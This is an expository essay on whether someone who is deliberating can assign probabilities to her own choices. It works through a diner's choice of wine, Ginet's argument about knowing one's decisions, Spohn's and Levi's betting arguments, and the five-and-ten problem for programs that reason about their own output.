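# Predicting one's own choices: does deliberation rule out prediction?

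## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Deliberation is working out what to do, and prediction is working out what will happen. A person choosing between two acts can apparently ask both whether to do one of them and how likely she is to do it. Several philosophers and decision theorists hold that someone still deciding cannot know which act she will choose, and the more radical add that she has, or should have, no probability for what she will choose. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had argued for the radical version in 1977. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Wlodek Rabinowicz, 2002) connects the idea to Kant, who distinguished viewing an action as a natural event from viewing it from the standpoint of freedom. The modern claim narrows this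 to a contrast between the person deliberating and someone watching her. The dispute matters for decision theory and game theory, where some standard models give an agent probabilities for her own moves.

### A diner and two wines

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek argues against the claim with an everyday example. A diner is still deciding between red and white wine when the waiter asks how likely she is to order the red. She leans slightly towards it and answers "two in three". Hájek finds nothing wrong with her having that degree of confidence while she is still deciding, but Spohn and Levi do.

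In her answer, the diner reports a credence, which is a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An option is an act that she takes to be open to her in the choice she is now making, and she has two, ordering red and ordering white. An option-credence is her credence, while deliberating, that she will take a given one of these options, such as her 2/3 for ordering red. If she also has a credence of 0.8 that tonight's red is a good bottle, that is not an option-credence, because the quality of the bottle is not up to her.

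Philosophers of probability often measure credences by bets. Suppose a bet pays $10 if the red is good and nothing if it is poor. If the diner is equally willing to buy and to sell this bet at $8, her betting rate is the price divided by the prize, 8/10 or 0.8, which matches her credence. It is much less clear whether this method works for a bet on what she will order, and several arguments for the claim start from that question.

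Two more terms, expected utility and admissibility, concern how she ought to choose. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a good red is worth 10 to her, a poor red 0, and the white, which she knows well, a sure 6. The expected utility of the red is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and that of the white is 6. An option is admissible if the principles of rational choice do not rule it out. If the only principle is to maximise expected utility, only the red is admissible. If the white were also worth 8, both would be admissible, and Hájek remarks that his own choices between red and white are often ties of this sort.

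The calculation did not use the 2/3. The diner needed a credence about the bottle but not about her order. Much of the case against option-credences is based on that observation.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that the slogan conflates. The weak thesis is that an agent who is making a choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero," to his options. The strong thesis is that he "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them.

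The diner shows how the two theses differ. Her credences of 2/3 in red and 1/3 in white are not extreme, so she fits the weak thesis. But she is a counterexample to the strong thesis or, if that thesis is read as a norm, she violates it. The strong thesis implies the weak one, since someone with no option-credences has no extreme ones, but the converse fails because someone with no extreme option-credences may still have intermediate ones. A person can therefore consistently accept the weak thesis and reject the strong one.

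The weak thesis has some immediate appeal. If the diner were certain that she was going to order the red, it would be natural to say that she had finished choosing. But this doesn't support the strong thesis and, if anything, counts against it. Hájek points out that people who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty available. So it is natural to start by assuming that the diner may have option-credences, and anyone who denies this needs to give an argument.

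Rabinowicz notes that the weak thesis comes in several versions. Some writers deny that the agent can be certain she will make a given choice, others that she can believe it, and others that she can know it. These versions are not equivalent, since a diner with a credence of 0.95 in ordering red is not certain of it but may well believe it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Rabinowicz, Levi (2007) prefers another version, on which every option must remain a serious possibility for the agent. He also points out that every version allows the diner to be certain that she will order red or white. On his formulation of the strong thesis, she has no credence for anything more specific. If the list had three wines, she could be certain of ordering one of the three, but she should have no credence for "red" or for "red or white".

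The word "prediction" in the slogan can mislead, because in ordinary use a prediction is a forecast that some particular thing will happen, and one can have credences without making any forecast. In Hájek's example of a lottery with a million tickets, he gives each ticket a one-in-a-million credence of winning and predicts nothing about the winner. Levi likewise separates predictions that express full belief, which are true or false, from those that express judgements of probability, which in his view are neither. The weak thesis concerns full belief, while the strong thesis also covers the diner's hesitant "two in three" and would cover "one in two", which hardly anybody would call a prediction.

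### What falls under the claim

Defenders of the strong thesis allow that human choices are predictable. The waiter may have seen this customer order red on nine evenings out of ten, and he can have a credence of 0.9 that she will do so again. On their view, the problem arises only when she tries to predict her own choice while she is making it.

Most of them also let her predict her own choices at other times. At lunch, before thinking about the wine list, she could have a credence of 1/2 that she would order red that evening. Levi holds that a person can predict her own later choices in the same way as she predicts other people's. Rabinowicz reports, however, that Frederic Schick extends the weak thesis to options the agent expects to face later, because one can agonise over them in advance. He also reports that Spohn considered a similar extension of the strong thesis in 1978 but dropped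 it in 1999. It is more sensible to restrict the theses to the present choice. Otherwise nobody could plan a sequence of decisions, because the merit of a first step often depends on what one expects to do at the next.

The claim has an odd consequence, which both Hájek and Rabinowicz stress. Once the diner opens the wine list, she can no longer hold the probability of 1/2 that she held at lunch, even though she has learned nothing that discredits the evidence for it.

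The claim is also about unconditional probabilities. The diner may say that she is 95 per cent likely to order the red if the white turns out to be corked, because the strong thesis does not apply to conditional credences. It also does not apply to credences about whether an agent will do what she has chosen. Levi thinks an act counts as an option only when the agent is certain that she will perform it if she chooses it, but nobody in the debate objects to her wondering whether she will carry out tomorrow a plan she makes today.

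In another direction the claim spreads further than one might expect. Suppose that the diner thinks a headache tomorrow 40 per cent likely if she drinks the red and 10 per cent likely if she drinks the white. Suppose also that she has an overall credence of 0.3 in having a headache. Rabinowicz gives the formula that connects these numbers. Where A is the act and E is an event whose probability depends on it,

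P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not-A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not-A)].

For the diner this is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.4 − 0.1), or 2/3. Her credence that she will get a headache, together with her opinions about how likely each wine is to give her one, fixes her credence that she will order red. If she is not allowed a credence about ordering red, she is not allowed an overall credence about the headache either, or about any other event she thinks is more likely on one choice than on the other. Spohn and Levi both accept this. Hájek considers it a drawback, and gives the example of a man choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. While he deliberates, he can have no credence that his wife will worry.

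The claim allows the diner conditional credences, but it limits which ones she can have together. If she has a credence for a headache given each wine, and also a credence for having ordered red given a headache and given none, these four numbers will usually determine how likely she is to order red. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the claim can reply that the diner needs only the first two, because she can compare the wines by what each one leads to, without reasoning back from the headache to the wine.

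The wine example is useful because it involves no weakness of will, so whatever is wrong with the diner's "two in three" must come from the fact that she is choosing. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), a reply to Hájek, thinks the example is too easy, because once the diner decides, the act is almost sure to follow. For Vavova, the real puzzle concerns acts such as giving up smoking, where a person has good evidence that she will fail. Hieronymi (2026), in the draft *Prediction and Decision*, notes that philosophers have focused on "unhappy" cases of self-prediction, such as the procrastinating professor who foresees that he will not write a review he has strong reason to write. The draft instead considers people who predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

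### Impossible, irrational or useless

The literature contains at least three accounts of what is supposed to be wrong with predicting one's own choice while deliberating, and an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that a person who is really deliberating cannot have option-credences, that is, credences about which option she will choose. Rabinowicz's "does not assign" suggests this reading, and a single diner who had a credence of 2/3 while still choosing would refute it. Hájek thinks such people are common. While still deliberating, the diner can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than to drink a shot of petrol, which is also on the menu. Similarly, when someone is torn between job offers from two universities and one dean adds $10,000 to the salary,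 her probability of accepting that offer naturally goes up, even though she is far from decided.

A defender can retreat to a milder version of the claim, described by Rabinowicz, on which the agent can switch freely between predicting and choosing but cannot do both at once. On this version, the diner who answers the waiter briefly stops choosing a wine. Rabinowicz also records a doubt from the philosopher Howard Sobel, who points out that when someone interrupts us with such a question, we seem to find an opinion we already had. Yang Liu and Huw Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that much depends on what one means by "credence". If the diner still remembers her lunchtime estimate of 1/2 at seven o'clock, and one still calls it a credence, then the impossibility claim is trivially false. They defend a version of the claim that uses a narrower sense of the word, tied to the first-person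 point of view.

Hájek himself targets the charge that such credences are irrational. On this version of the claim, the diner can have a credence of 2/3, but having it is a mistake, as it would be if her credences in red and in not-red added up to more than 1. Actual diners with such credences do not refute the charge, since people often make mistakes. But the charge needs a principle that she has broken, and the ordinary rules of probability do not supply one, because 2/3 and 1/3 satisfy them.

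Levi, the most prominent defender of the strong thesis, makes a more modest claim than either. He grants that a deliberating agent could assign probabilities to her options without incoherence, but calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in deciding. He still concludes that she should not assign them, because he thinks probabilities are for working out expected values. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks, as Hájek does, that a credence can simply record how unsure a person is.

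Some philosophers hold weaker positions. Vavova accepts that option-credences are neither impossible nor irrational, and says only that they do not bear on a deliberating person's thinking in the way they otherwise would. The decision theorist James Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price discuss this thesis in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. The diner could agree with Joyce and still keep her credence of 2/3.

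This all applies to institutions too, with complications. A ministry or company that has not yet made a decision may still tell the public how likely it is to decide one way, and people will make plans based on that number. Hájek notes that we regard groups as agents that deliberate and have credences, so the claim should hold for them if it holds for anyone, though he finds it especially implausible there. One office, after all, can estimate what the board will decide while the board is still arguing. It is not obvious whether that estimate belongs to the deliberating agent or to a well-placed observer. This matters because the public has to judge whether it has been given a probability based on evidence, a hint of what the board would like to do, or a commitment it can hold the institution to. The number may also be very useful to the people affected by the decision even if it doesn't help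 the board make it.

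## Whether one can know a decision before making it

In "Can the Will Be Caused?" (1962), the American philosopher Carl Ginet argued that nobody can know their own decision before making it. This is the knowledge version of the weak thesis. He went on to conclude that decisions have no causes. If he was right, the diner's choice of wine is an exception to the ordinary course of nature, and she can discover this just by thinking about what deciding is. His claim about knowledge is much easier to defend than his conclusion about causes.

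### Ginet's argument

Ginet's thesis, quoted in Kapitan's *Can God Make up His Mind?* (1984), is that knowing a decision before making it is "conceptually impossible". The steps below follow the reasoning as set out in Oldenquist's encyclopedia article *Self-Prediction* (1967), not Ginet's own text.

1. To decide is to make up one's mind about what one will try to do.
2. Suppose that the diner knows at six o'clock what she will try to order at seven. Then either she has already made up her mind, or she believes that her order is not up to her.
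3. If she has made up her mind, she has nothing left to decide. If she believes that her order is not up to her, she has nothing to decide either.
4. So she cannot know at six what she will decide at seven.
5. If decisions could have causes, it would be possible for the diner to learn the causes of her own decision and work out from them what it will be.
6. Since that is not possible, decisions cannot have causes.

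The claim that one cannot know a decision before making it rests on the nature of deciding, not on the limits of self-knowledge. It would apply even to a diner with perfect insight into her own tastes.

The conclusion about causes extends to actions. If ordering the red requires a decision to order it, any set of causes that is enough to bring about the order must include that decision. If the decision has no cause, then nothing before the decision was enough to bring about the order. Kapitan also uses the argument to defend Richard La Croix, who argued that a God who has always known every future event cannot make decisions, because there was never a time when he did not know what he would do.

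### What counts as having already decided

Much depends on the premise that someone who knows what she will do has either made up her mind or thinks the matter is out of her hands. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued for a similar premise in "Decision, Intention and Certainty" (1958), and their paper helps explain its appeal. The diner may be certain, on the evidence of past evenings, that a third glass will give her a headache. She may also be certain that she will leave at ten, simply because she has decided to. This second certainty, which does not rest on evidence about her habits, is close to what G. E. M. Anscombe called knowledge without observation. Hampshire and Hart hold that if she claims, on the basis of evidence, to be certain that she will do something, she implies that the act will be to some degree involuntary, like the headache. Oldenquist attributes the premise to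 the Oxford philosopher David Pears as well, and Rabinowicz lists Pears's essay "Predicting and Deciding" among the defences of the weak thesis.

Philip Quinn, in a reply to La Croix that Kapitan discusses, offered a case that seems to fit neither alternative. Smith knows that if White invites him to a concert, he will decide to go. When he learns that White will invite him tomorrow morning, he infers that tomorrow he will decide to go. He therefore seems to know his decision a day before he makes it.

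Kapitan answers that forming a decision is different from rehearsing one. Someone who decides at night to swim at nine, and thinks of the swim with the same intention when he wakes, has decided only once. Smith presumably knows that he would accept an invitation because he already intends to accept one if it comes. He decides as soon as he hears that it is coming, and in the morning he will only rehearse the decision. Kapitan finds another case more promising. A man hates winter sports, but his fiancée loves to ski, and he knows that his tastes will come to match hers. So he knows that he will decide to go skiing next winter. Even here, he may not really know that his tastes will change, and he may already intend to go, since he is so eager to please her.

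Suppose that Smith dislikes concerts and has resolved to refuse White's invitation, but White has persuaded him to go on each of thirty earlier occasions. Smith has excellent evidence that he will give in again, and he expects to. He has not yet decided to go, and he believes he could refuse, so he is already annoyed with himself for not doing so. Kapitan's response to cases of weak will is that the agent may already intend to give in, because an intention is a disposition to think and act in a certain way, and people can have contradictory intentions. But if every disposition to give in counts as an intention to give in, this response protects Ginet's thesis from counterexamples only by removing most of its content, since any good evidence about what Smith will decide is likely to be evidence of some disposition of his.

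Oldenquist raises a different difficulty. If deciding ends ignorance, the diner should know something after deciding that she did not know before. It can't be that she will order the red, because she may still falter, change her mind or die before the waiter comes back. Oldenquist concludes that she learns nothing beyond the decision itself. If so, evidence about what she will order does not give her the knowledge she lacks until she decides, and it is less clear why having that evidence should stop her from deciding.

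It is also unclear how much ordinary experience supports Ginet. A person who is asked while deliberating whether she knows what she will choose will probably say that she hasn't made up her mind yet. Kapitan takes this answer seriously but thinks it shows less than Ginet needs. It shows that she believes she has not decided, and perhaps that she believes she does not know. People sometimes know things without noticing that they know them, and the diner may have a justified belief, to which she is paying no attention, that she will order the red.

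### From ignorance to causes

A decision could still have a cause even if nobody can know her own decision in advance. Oldenquist cites A. J. Stenner for the objection that an event can be predictable in principle without being predictable in every possible circumstance. Ginet's argument is compatible with the waiter working out the diner's decision from its causes.

Other facts are hidden from one person in the same way and still have causes. Because his parents kept quiet, a man may die without ever learning that he was adopted. He cannot know in advance that this will happen, because knowing it would make it false. Hájek uses Roy Sorensen's term "blindspots" for propositions that a person cannot know or cannot rationally believe. The diner's coming decision might be a blindspot only for her.

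Oldenquist also describes a separate argument against self-prediction, and it damages Ginet's case. Suppose that certain circumstances are in fact enough to make the diner decide on red, and that she knows everything about the past and all the laws of nature. To know that the circumstances are enough, she must know that nothing else will tip her towards white. Her own prediction might do so, since people sometimes do the opposite of what they expect of themselves. So she checks, and finds that the prediction will make no difference. But this finding is a new thought that might also tip her, and she has to check that too. Each check adds a thought that the earlier checks did not cover, so she never finishes.

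If this regress is sound, a decision can have causes even though the person making it could never work it out from them. Ginet's argument requires this to be impossible. A defender of Ginet could reply that the person deciding need not check her thoughts one at a time, because all the checks would be covered by a general law on which her opinion of the wines affects her choice and her thoughts about her own predictions never do. That reply has some force against the regress but does not answer Stenner.

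The regress also doesn't show anything special about free beings. Oldenquist imagines a machine that can do x or y. Someone announces a prediction by feeding it a punched card, and the machine is built to do whichever of the two the card does not predict. Nobody can announce a correct prediction this way, but the machine has no free will, and its behaviour is caused, like any other machine's.

### Limits on self-knowledge

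In "Self-Knowledge, Uncertainty and Choice" (1979), Frederic Schick used the weak thesis to argue that a person making a choice must be ignorant of something about herself. If the diner knew her beliefs and preferences, and knew that she would choose whatever they favoured, she could infer what she would choose. If choosing requires that she not know this, she must lack some of that self-knowledge. Rabinowicz explains how this affects game theory, which often assumes that all players know that they are all rational. A player who knows that he is rational, and can work out which moves are rational, knows that he will not make any others. Schick later proposed that each player needs beliefs only about the other players' rationality.

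That works for games in which everyone moves once. It is harder to apply if the weak thesis also covers future choices, as Schick thinks it does. Rabinowicz gives an example with two players, X and Y. X can stop at once, which gives each of them 9, or go on. If he goes on, Y can stop, which gives them both nothing, or go on. X then has the last move, which gives each of them 10 if he goes on and nothing if he stops. Both do best if they go on throughout, but X has reason to begin only if he can count on himself to go on at the last move. Rabinowicz concludes that Schick's extension would sometimes make this kind of reasoning impossible. The objection is somewhat weaker if the thesis rules out only certainty about future choices, because X does not need to be certain. If he is sure of Y, he should begin as long as his credence that he will go on at his last move is above 0.9, since his expected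 payoff is then more than 9. He could not have that credence if the thesis ruled out all credences about future choices.

In "Can Free Choice Be Known?" (1994), the economic theorist Itzhak Gilboa treated the question as one about models. As Hájek reads him, a theorist should not represent a rational agent as having credences about her own options. This is more radical than Ginet's thesis, because it excludes the diner's "two in three" as well as certainty. It is also harder to refute by example, because it is a recommendation about what to put into a model. Finding someone who has such credences would show only that the model leaves something out, and most useful models do.

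### Levi's serious possibility

In Levi's version of the weak thesis, something is a "serious possibility" for the diner if it is compatible with everything she fully believes, meaning everything she takes for granted with no real doubt. It is a serious possibility for her that tonight's red wine is corked, but not that the restaurant is on the moon.

If an option only has to be possible in this sense, a choice can be open without being uncaused. Kapitan considers several things people might mean when they regard a future act as open. One is that neither the act nor its omission follows from what they believe at the time, which is very close to Levi's condition. Kapitan notes that a determinist can then deliberate without inconsistency. He may believe that the state of the world at noon has already settled what he will order, as long as his beliefs don't imply what the order will be. In another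 article, Kapitan reports that Richard Taylor held a stronger view, that a person who is deliberating must take her choice to be undetermined. But a determinist in a restaurant still has to read the menu and choose something, and he doesn't seem confused when he does.

Levi says that the weak thesis is false as Rabinowicz words it, and gives two reasons. One is that the diner is certain she will order red or white. Levi calls this a quibble, and it is doubtful that it is even a counterexample, because Rabinowicz rules out extreme probabilities only for the options, and "red or white" is not one of the options.

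The other reason is that an event can have probability 0 without being impossible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, there is probability 0 that the proportion of heads will fail to converge to one half. Failure is still logically possible, and Levi does not rule it out as a serious possibility. The same can happen with infinitely many options. Suppose that the diner may raise her glass at any instant in the next minute, and that she thinks all the instants equally likely. Each must have probability 0, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. But she has not ruled any of them out. This state of mind is compatible with Levi's weak thesis but not with Rabinowicz's wording. (Levi's strong thesis would forbid the probabilities anyway, but the weak thesis is meant to stand without it.) Rabinowicz acknowledges the point in a note and sets it aside,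 since it does not arise in choices between a few options.

### Being sure and being unable

Levi infers that once a person is certain she won't do something, it is no longer an option for her. He later uses this as a premise in an argument about betting. Rabinowicz points out that Levi's premise rules out the act even if she believes that she has the power to do it and that it would be the best thing to do.

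An obvious objection is that the diner is able to drink the petrol on Hájek's menu, even though she is certain that she won't. Kapitan describes a closer case, in which Sally goes into an ice cream shop. She believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it, but she dislikes it and it gives her a rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Kapitan thinks that she no longer regards chocolate as an open alternative. This plausibly describes what Sally is thinking about, but it does not mean that she is unable to have chocolate.

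Rabinowicz takes from a draft by Erik Carlson a useful distinction between certainty that would survive deliberation and certainty that depends on not deliberating. If Sally believes she would reject chocolate even after thinking it over, she has little reason to think it over. But another customer may be sure she won't have sorbet only because she never looks at the sorbets, while believing she might well have one if she did look. Her certainty does not prevent her from starting to deliberate about sorbet.

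The difference matters when someone is certain that he will behave badly, such as a debtor who is certain that he won't repay a loan. If repaying is not an option for him, the principles of rational choice cannot require him to choose it, and he escapes criticism under them just by being certain. Levi thinks that people can give up a belief in order to make a choice, so he can reply that repaying becomes an option again if the debtor stops taking it for granted that he won't repay. But this reply concedes that the debtor had the power to repay all along, and it leaves open why he should have to change his mind about the future before anyone can tell him what he ought to do.

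### Checking a choice

A person can also be sure of what she will choose and still examine her options. Oldenquist considers someone who has tentatively decided, plans to reconsider at the last moment, and thinks she knows what she will decide then. If she does not deliberate again, she merely reaffirms the old decision. If she does deliberate again, Oldenquist maintains that she cannot have known the result in advance, even when it matches her tentative decision.

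This last claim seems too strong. An accountant who has added up a column twice knows the total, but she can still add it up a third time because her firm requires three checks. The third check is genuine, since she would look for a mistake if she got a different figure. Similarly, someone considering a house may have gone through the reasons on five mornings and favoured buying each time. That person can know that they will decide to buy at tomorrow's final review and still carry out the review properly.

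She cannot easily carry it out properly while treating the other result as completely ruled out. The case therefore counts against Ginet's thesis about knowledge but not against Levi's thesis about full belief. Ginet could insist that knowledge requires ruling out every possibility of error. But then the accountant does not know the total either, and hardly anyone knows anything about the future, so the thesis would no longer show anything special about decisions.

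### A forecast from someone else

Suppose now that the evidence comes from an observer. The waiter hands the diner a slip predicting that she will order the red wine tonight. The waiter has made such a prediction on fifty earlier evenings, and each time she read the slip, compared the wines anyway and ordered the one named.

She has very good evidence about what she will order, and that evidence already accounts for the effect of reading the slip. But it gives her no reason to stop comparing the wines. The waiter's record comes from evenings when she did compare them, so it doesn't cover a case in which she lets the slip decide for her. She can believe the forecast and still regard the order as up to her, because he has forecast the result of her own deliberation.

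Hájek describes someone who studies an unnamed agent's options, preferences and habits, forms credences about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. He finds it odd that her credences should suddenly vanish. It would be just as odd for her to lose knowledge, if her evidence had been strong enough to provide it. A defender of Ginet can correctly answer that the discovery puts her in a position to prove the forecast wrong, but that is no evidence that she will.

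In chapter 6 of *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman imagines finding a library book that tells the story of his life, including his future. He reads what he is going to do, and he does it. This involves no contradiction, because the writer may have taken into account how reading the book would affect him. Rabinowicz nevertheless lists Goldman as a supporter of the weak thesis. The positions are compatible, since an agent can have a correct forecast without being certain that it is correct.

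### Agents that defy predictions

With some agents, a forecaster cannot correct for the effect of showing them the forecast. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes Bob, who does the opposite of any forecast he sees. A machine predicts him with 99 per cent accuracy when he cannot see its output, but it cannot show him a correct forecast. Askell compares this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input, which no program can solve in every case.

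Programs that reason about their own output can have the opposite problem, in which a bad prediction makes itself true. In the "five-and-ten" problem, a program must take a $5 or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would pay, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

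1. Suppose that S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true. So is the second half, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the program's system of logic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can prove S.

Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

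The rule meant to block this argument is nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe". If the program proves that it won't take a bill, it takes that bill at once. The argument then fails at its first step, because the system cannot show that a proof of S would lead to the $5 without ruling out that the rule will make the program take the $10, which it cannot do. Unless the system proves falsehoods, the program will never find a proof that it won't take the $10, so both bills remain open to it in roughly Levi's sense.

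## Arguments from betting on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi object even to the diner's hesitant "two in three", and each argues from bets. If she has a credence that she will order the red, the price she would pay for a bet on doing so should reflect it. Spohn argues that no single price reflects such a credence, while Levi argues that one does but that it would leave her with nothing to choose.

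### How a bet measures a credence

Suppose that a bet on a proposition A costs C and pays a prize of S if A is true. The buyer gains S − C if A is true and loses C if it is false. If her credence in A is P(A), the bet is worth to her, on average,

P(A) × (S − C) − (1 − P(A)) × C = P(A) × S − C.

The seller's average gain is C − P(A) × S, the negative of the buyer's. Both are zero when P(A) = C/S. At a lower price she would rather buy the bet, and at a higher price she would rather sell it. So her betting rate equals her credence.

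The method assumes an idealised case in which the sums are small enough that twice the money is worth twice as much to her, and she doesn't suspect the bookmaker of knowing something she doesn't. It makes a state of mind measurable. It also supplies an argument for the rules of probability, because someone whose betting rates break those rules will accept a set of bets on which she is certain to lose money overall.

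Some philosophers go further and hold that a credence is a betting rate. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) call this the betting interpretation in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. They remark that definitions that equate a thing with the procedure for measuring it have survived for credences long after most other fields gave them up.

### Spohn on gain and odds

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, wanted to keep probabilities for acts out of models of decision making. One of his reasons was that, unlike with other bets, whether an agent will accept a bet on his own acts "does not depend on the betting odds, but only on his gain".

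Suppose the red is still worth 8 to the diner, but tonight's white is worth only 4, and a dollar is worth 1 on the same scale. Without any bets, she would order the red. A friend offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders the white. If she buys it and orders the white, she gets 4 from the wine and a net 5 from the bet, for a total of 9. That is more than the 8 she would get from the red, so the bet is worth taking. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, the white and the bet together are worth only 4 + 2 = 6, so she should refuse the bet and order the red.

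The prices and prizes are Rabinowicz's, and the ratio of price to prize is 2/3 for both bets. If the diner had a betting rate for ordering the white, she would treat the two bets alike. The table adds two more bets on the white to make the pattern clearer.

| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | White plus gain | Better than 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | 0.67 | 5 | 9 | yes |
| $4 | $6 | 0.67 | 2 | 6 | no |
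| $90 | $95 | 0.95 | 5 | 9 | yes |
| $1 | $3 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 | no |

She should pay $90 for a prize of $95 but refuse to pay $1 for a prize of $3, even though the first price is terrible by ordinary standards and the second is quite good. All that matters is whether the gain exceeds 4, the difference in value between the wines, and the gains here are 5 and 2.

The diner is also willing to sell these bets. If the friend offers her $90 for the $95 bet, she can take the money, order the red and keep it all. She is therefore willing both to buy and to sell this bet, and the same is true of the $15 bet at $10. Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude that there are too many fair bets on a person's own acts. A betting rate is supposed to be the ratio that all fair bets on a proposition share, and these bets share no ratio. If a credence is a betting rate, it follows, as Spohn concluded, that the diner has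 no credence that she will order the white.

### Being sure of one's own rationality

Rabinowicz objects that the calculation treats the diner as certain to order the white once she has bought the bet. If she has any doubt about that, she has to consider that she would lose the price of the bet if she bought it and then ordered the red.

Let q be her credence that she will order the white if she buys the bet. With a net gain of 5 and a price of C, buying is worth 9q + (8 − C)(1 − q), which is more than 8 only if q is greater than C/(C + 1). So q must be above 1/2 for a bet costing $1, above 10/11 (about 0.91) for one costing $10, and above about 0.99 for one costing $90. All three bets offer the same gain, so the amount she risks does matter, although Spohn says that it is of "no relevance whatsoever".

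Even if the order is entirely up to her, Rabinowicz points out, she may be sure that she will get the white if she decides on it and still be unsure whether buying the bet will lead her to decide on it. To remove that doubt, she would need to be certain that she will do whatever is best for her. But then, once she had worked out which wine was best, she could infer which one she would order, as in Schick's argument, and the weak thesis rules this out. Spohn's case for the strong thesis would then depend on denying the weak thesis.

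### When the offer changes the probability

Rabinowicz repairs the argument so that it no longer needs certainty. Suppose the diner's credence in ordering the white is 0.1 before anyone mentions a bet. The friend then offers her a $1 bet that pays $10 if she orders the white. The white and the gain together would be worth 13, so the bet is worth buying if her credence that she would then order the white is above 1/6. She thinks she will probably buy the bet, and will probably then order the white, so her credence in ordering the white may jump from 0.1 to 0.9 as soon as she hears the offer.

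A betting rate is a disposition to accept certain bets if someone offers them. Her credence of 0.1 cannot be such a disposition, because she no longer has that credence once the bet is offered. Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss a reply by Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, who hold that her betting rate matches the credence she has after the offer, and that this is the credence relevant to her behaviour. But people who use bets to find out someone's credence want to know what it was before they offered the bet.

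The repaired argument seems to rule out much more than credences about present options. Spohn discusses the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." He takes it to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, not to express a real probability for an act. Such a situation might be a winter day above 20 degrees, or one on which somebody offers him 1,000 marks to wear them. A large enough bet on his wearing shorts would be a similar offer, so if someone proposed one in August, his probability for wearing shorts in January would go up at once. By the reasoning of the repaired argument, he therefore couldn't have any credence in August about what he will wear in January, even though he isn't deliberating about it.

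Hájek similarly objects that deliberation doesn't appear in the premises of Spohn's original argument, so the argument should apply equally to acts the agent is not deliberating about.

One can try to protect credences about future acts by supposing that the agent forgets the bet as soon as he makes it and is reminded of it only after the act. A forgotten bet gives him no reason to put on shorts, so the offer doesn't change his credence. This is pure fiction, but Rabinowicz allows that betting rates already depend on fictions, such as the bookmaker with no private information. The difficulty is that the same fiction could protect the diner's credence about tonight's wine. A defender of the strong thesis will answer that the diner chooses the wine and the bet at the same moment, so she has no time to forget the bet.

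However, if she chooses a wine and a bet at the same moment, she seems to be making one choice among combinations of the two. Levi's argument begins with those combinations.

### Levi's four options

In *Rationality, prediction, and autonomous choice* (2012), a chapter first published as an article in 1989, Levi argues that the principles of rational choice we use to criticise our own choices cannot also serve as laws for predicting them. He uses his betting argument to describe what would go wrong if they could.

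Let the red be worth 8 and the white 4, as before, but suppose that the friend now offers a bet on the red, the wine that the diner prefers. The bet costs C and pays S. She has four options, with these values:

| | Order the red | Order the white |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet on the red | 8 + (S − C) | 4 − C |
| Refuse the bet | 8 | 4 |

Ordering the white, with or without the bet, is worse for her than refusing the bet and ordering the red. Taking the bet and ordering the red is even better if the bet costs less than the prize, and no worse if it costs the same. So she should be willing to pay up to $10 for a bet that pays $10 if she orders the red, which makes her betting rate for the red 1. Levi then reasons as follows.

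1. If her credence in ordering the red equals her betting rate, it is 1, and her credence in ordering the white is 0.
2. Her top price is exactly the prize, not a fraction less. Levi infers that she fully believes she will order the red.
3. Ordering the white is then not a serious possibility for her, since it conflicts with what she fully believes.
4. By the weak thesis, every option must be a serious possibility. So the white is not an option.
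5. The only option left is the red, which is also the only admissible one. The same happens in every choice, so the principles of rational choice never exclude anything.

Step 4 relies on the weak thesis. Without it, the white would still be an option even though she gives it a credence of 0, and the principle of maximising expected utility could exclude it. Levi admits that someone can consistently regard herself as having only one option. But he assumes that principles of choice must sometimes narrow the available options, and he calls the contrary result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid that result, he denies that she should have option-credences that are also her betting rates.

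The table of four options covers only buying bets. Suppose that the prize is $10 and that she can also sell the bet on the red. If she sells it for $5 and orders the white, she has 4 + 5, or 9, which is better than the 8 she gets from ordering the red without betting. So she would sell for $5 a bet that she would pay up to $10 to buy, and again there are too many fair bets. Levi can avoid this by keeping the prize below 4, the difference in value between the wines. If the prize is $2, she will not sell the bet for less than $2, because no price below that would make switching to the white worthwhile. Her buying and selling prices then agree, and the betting rate is 1.

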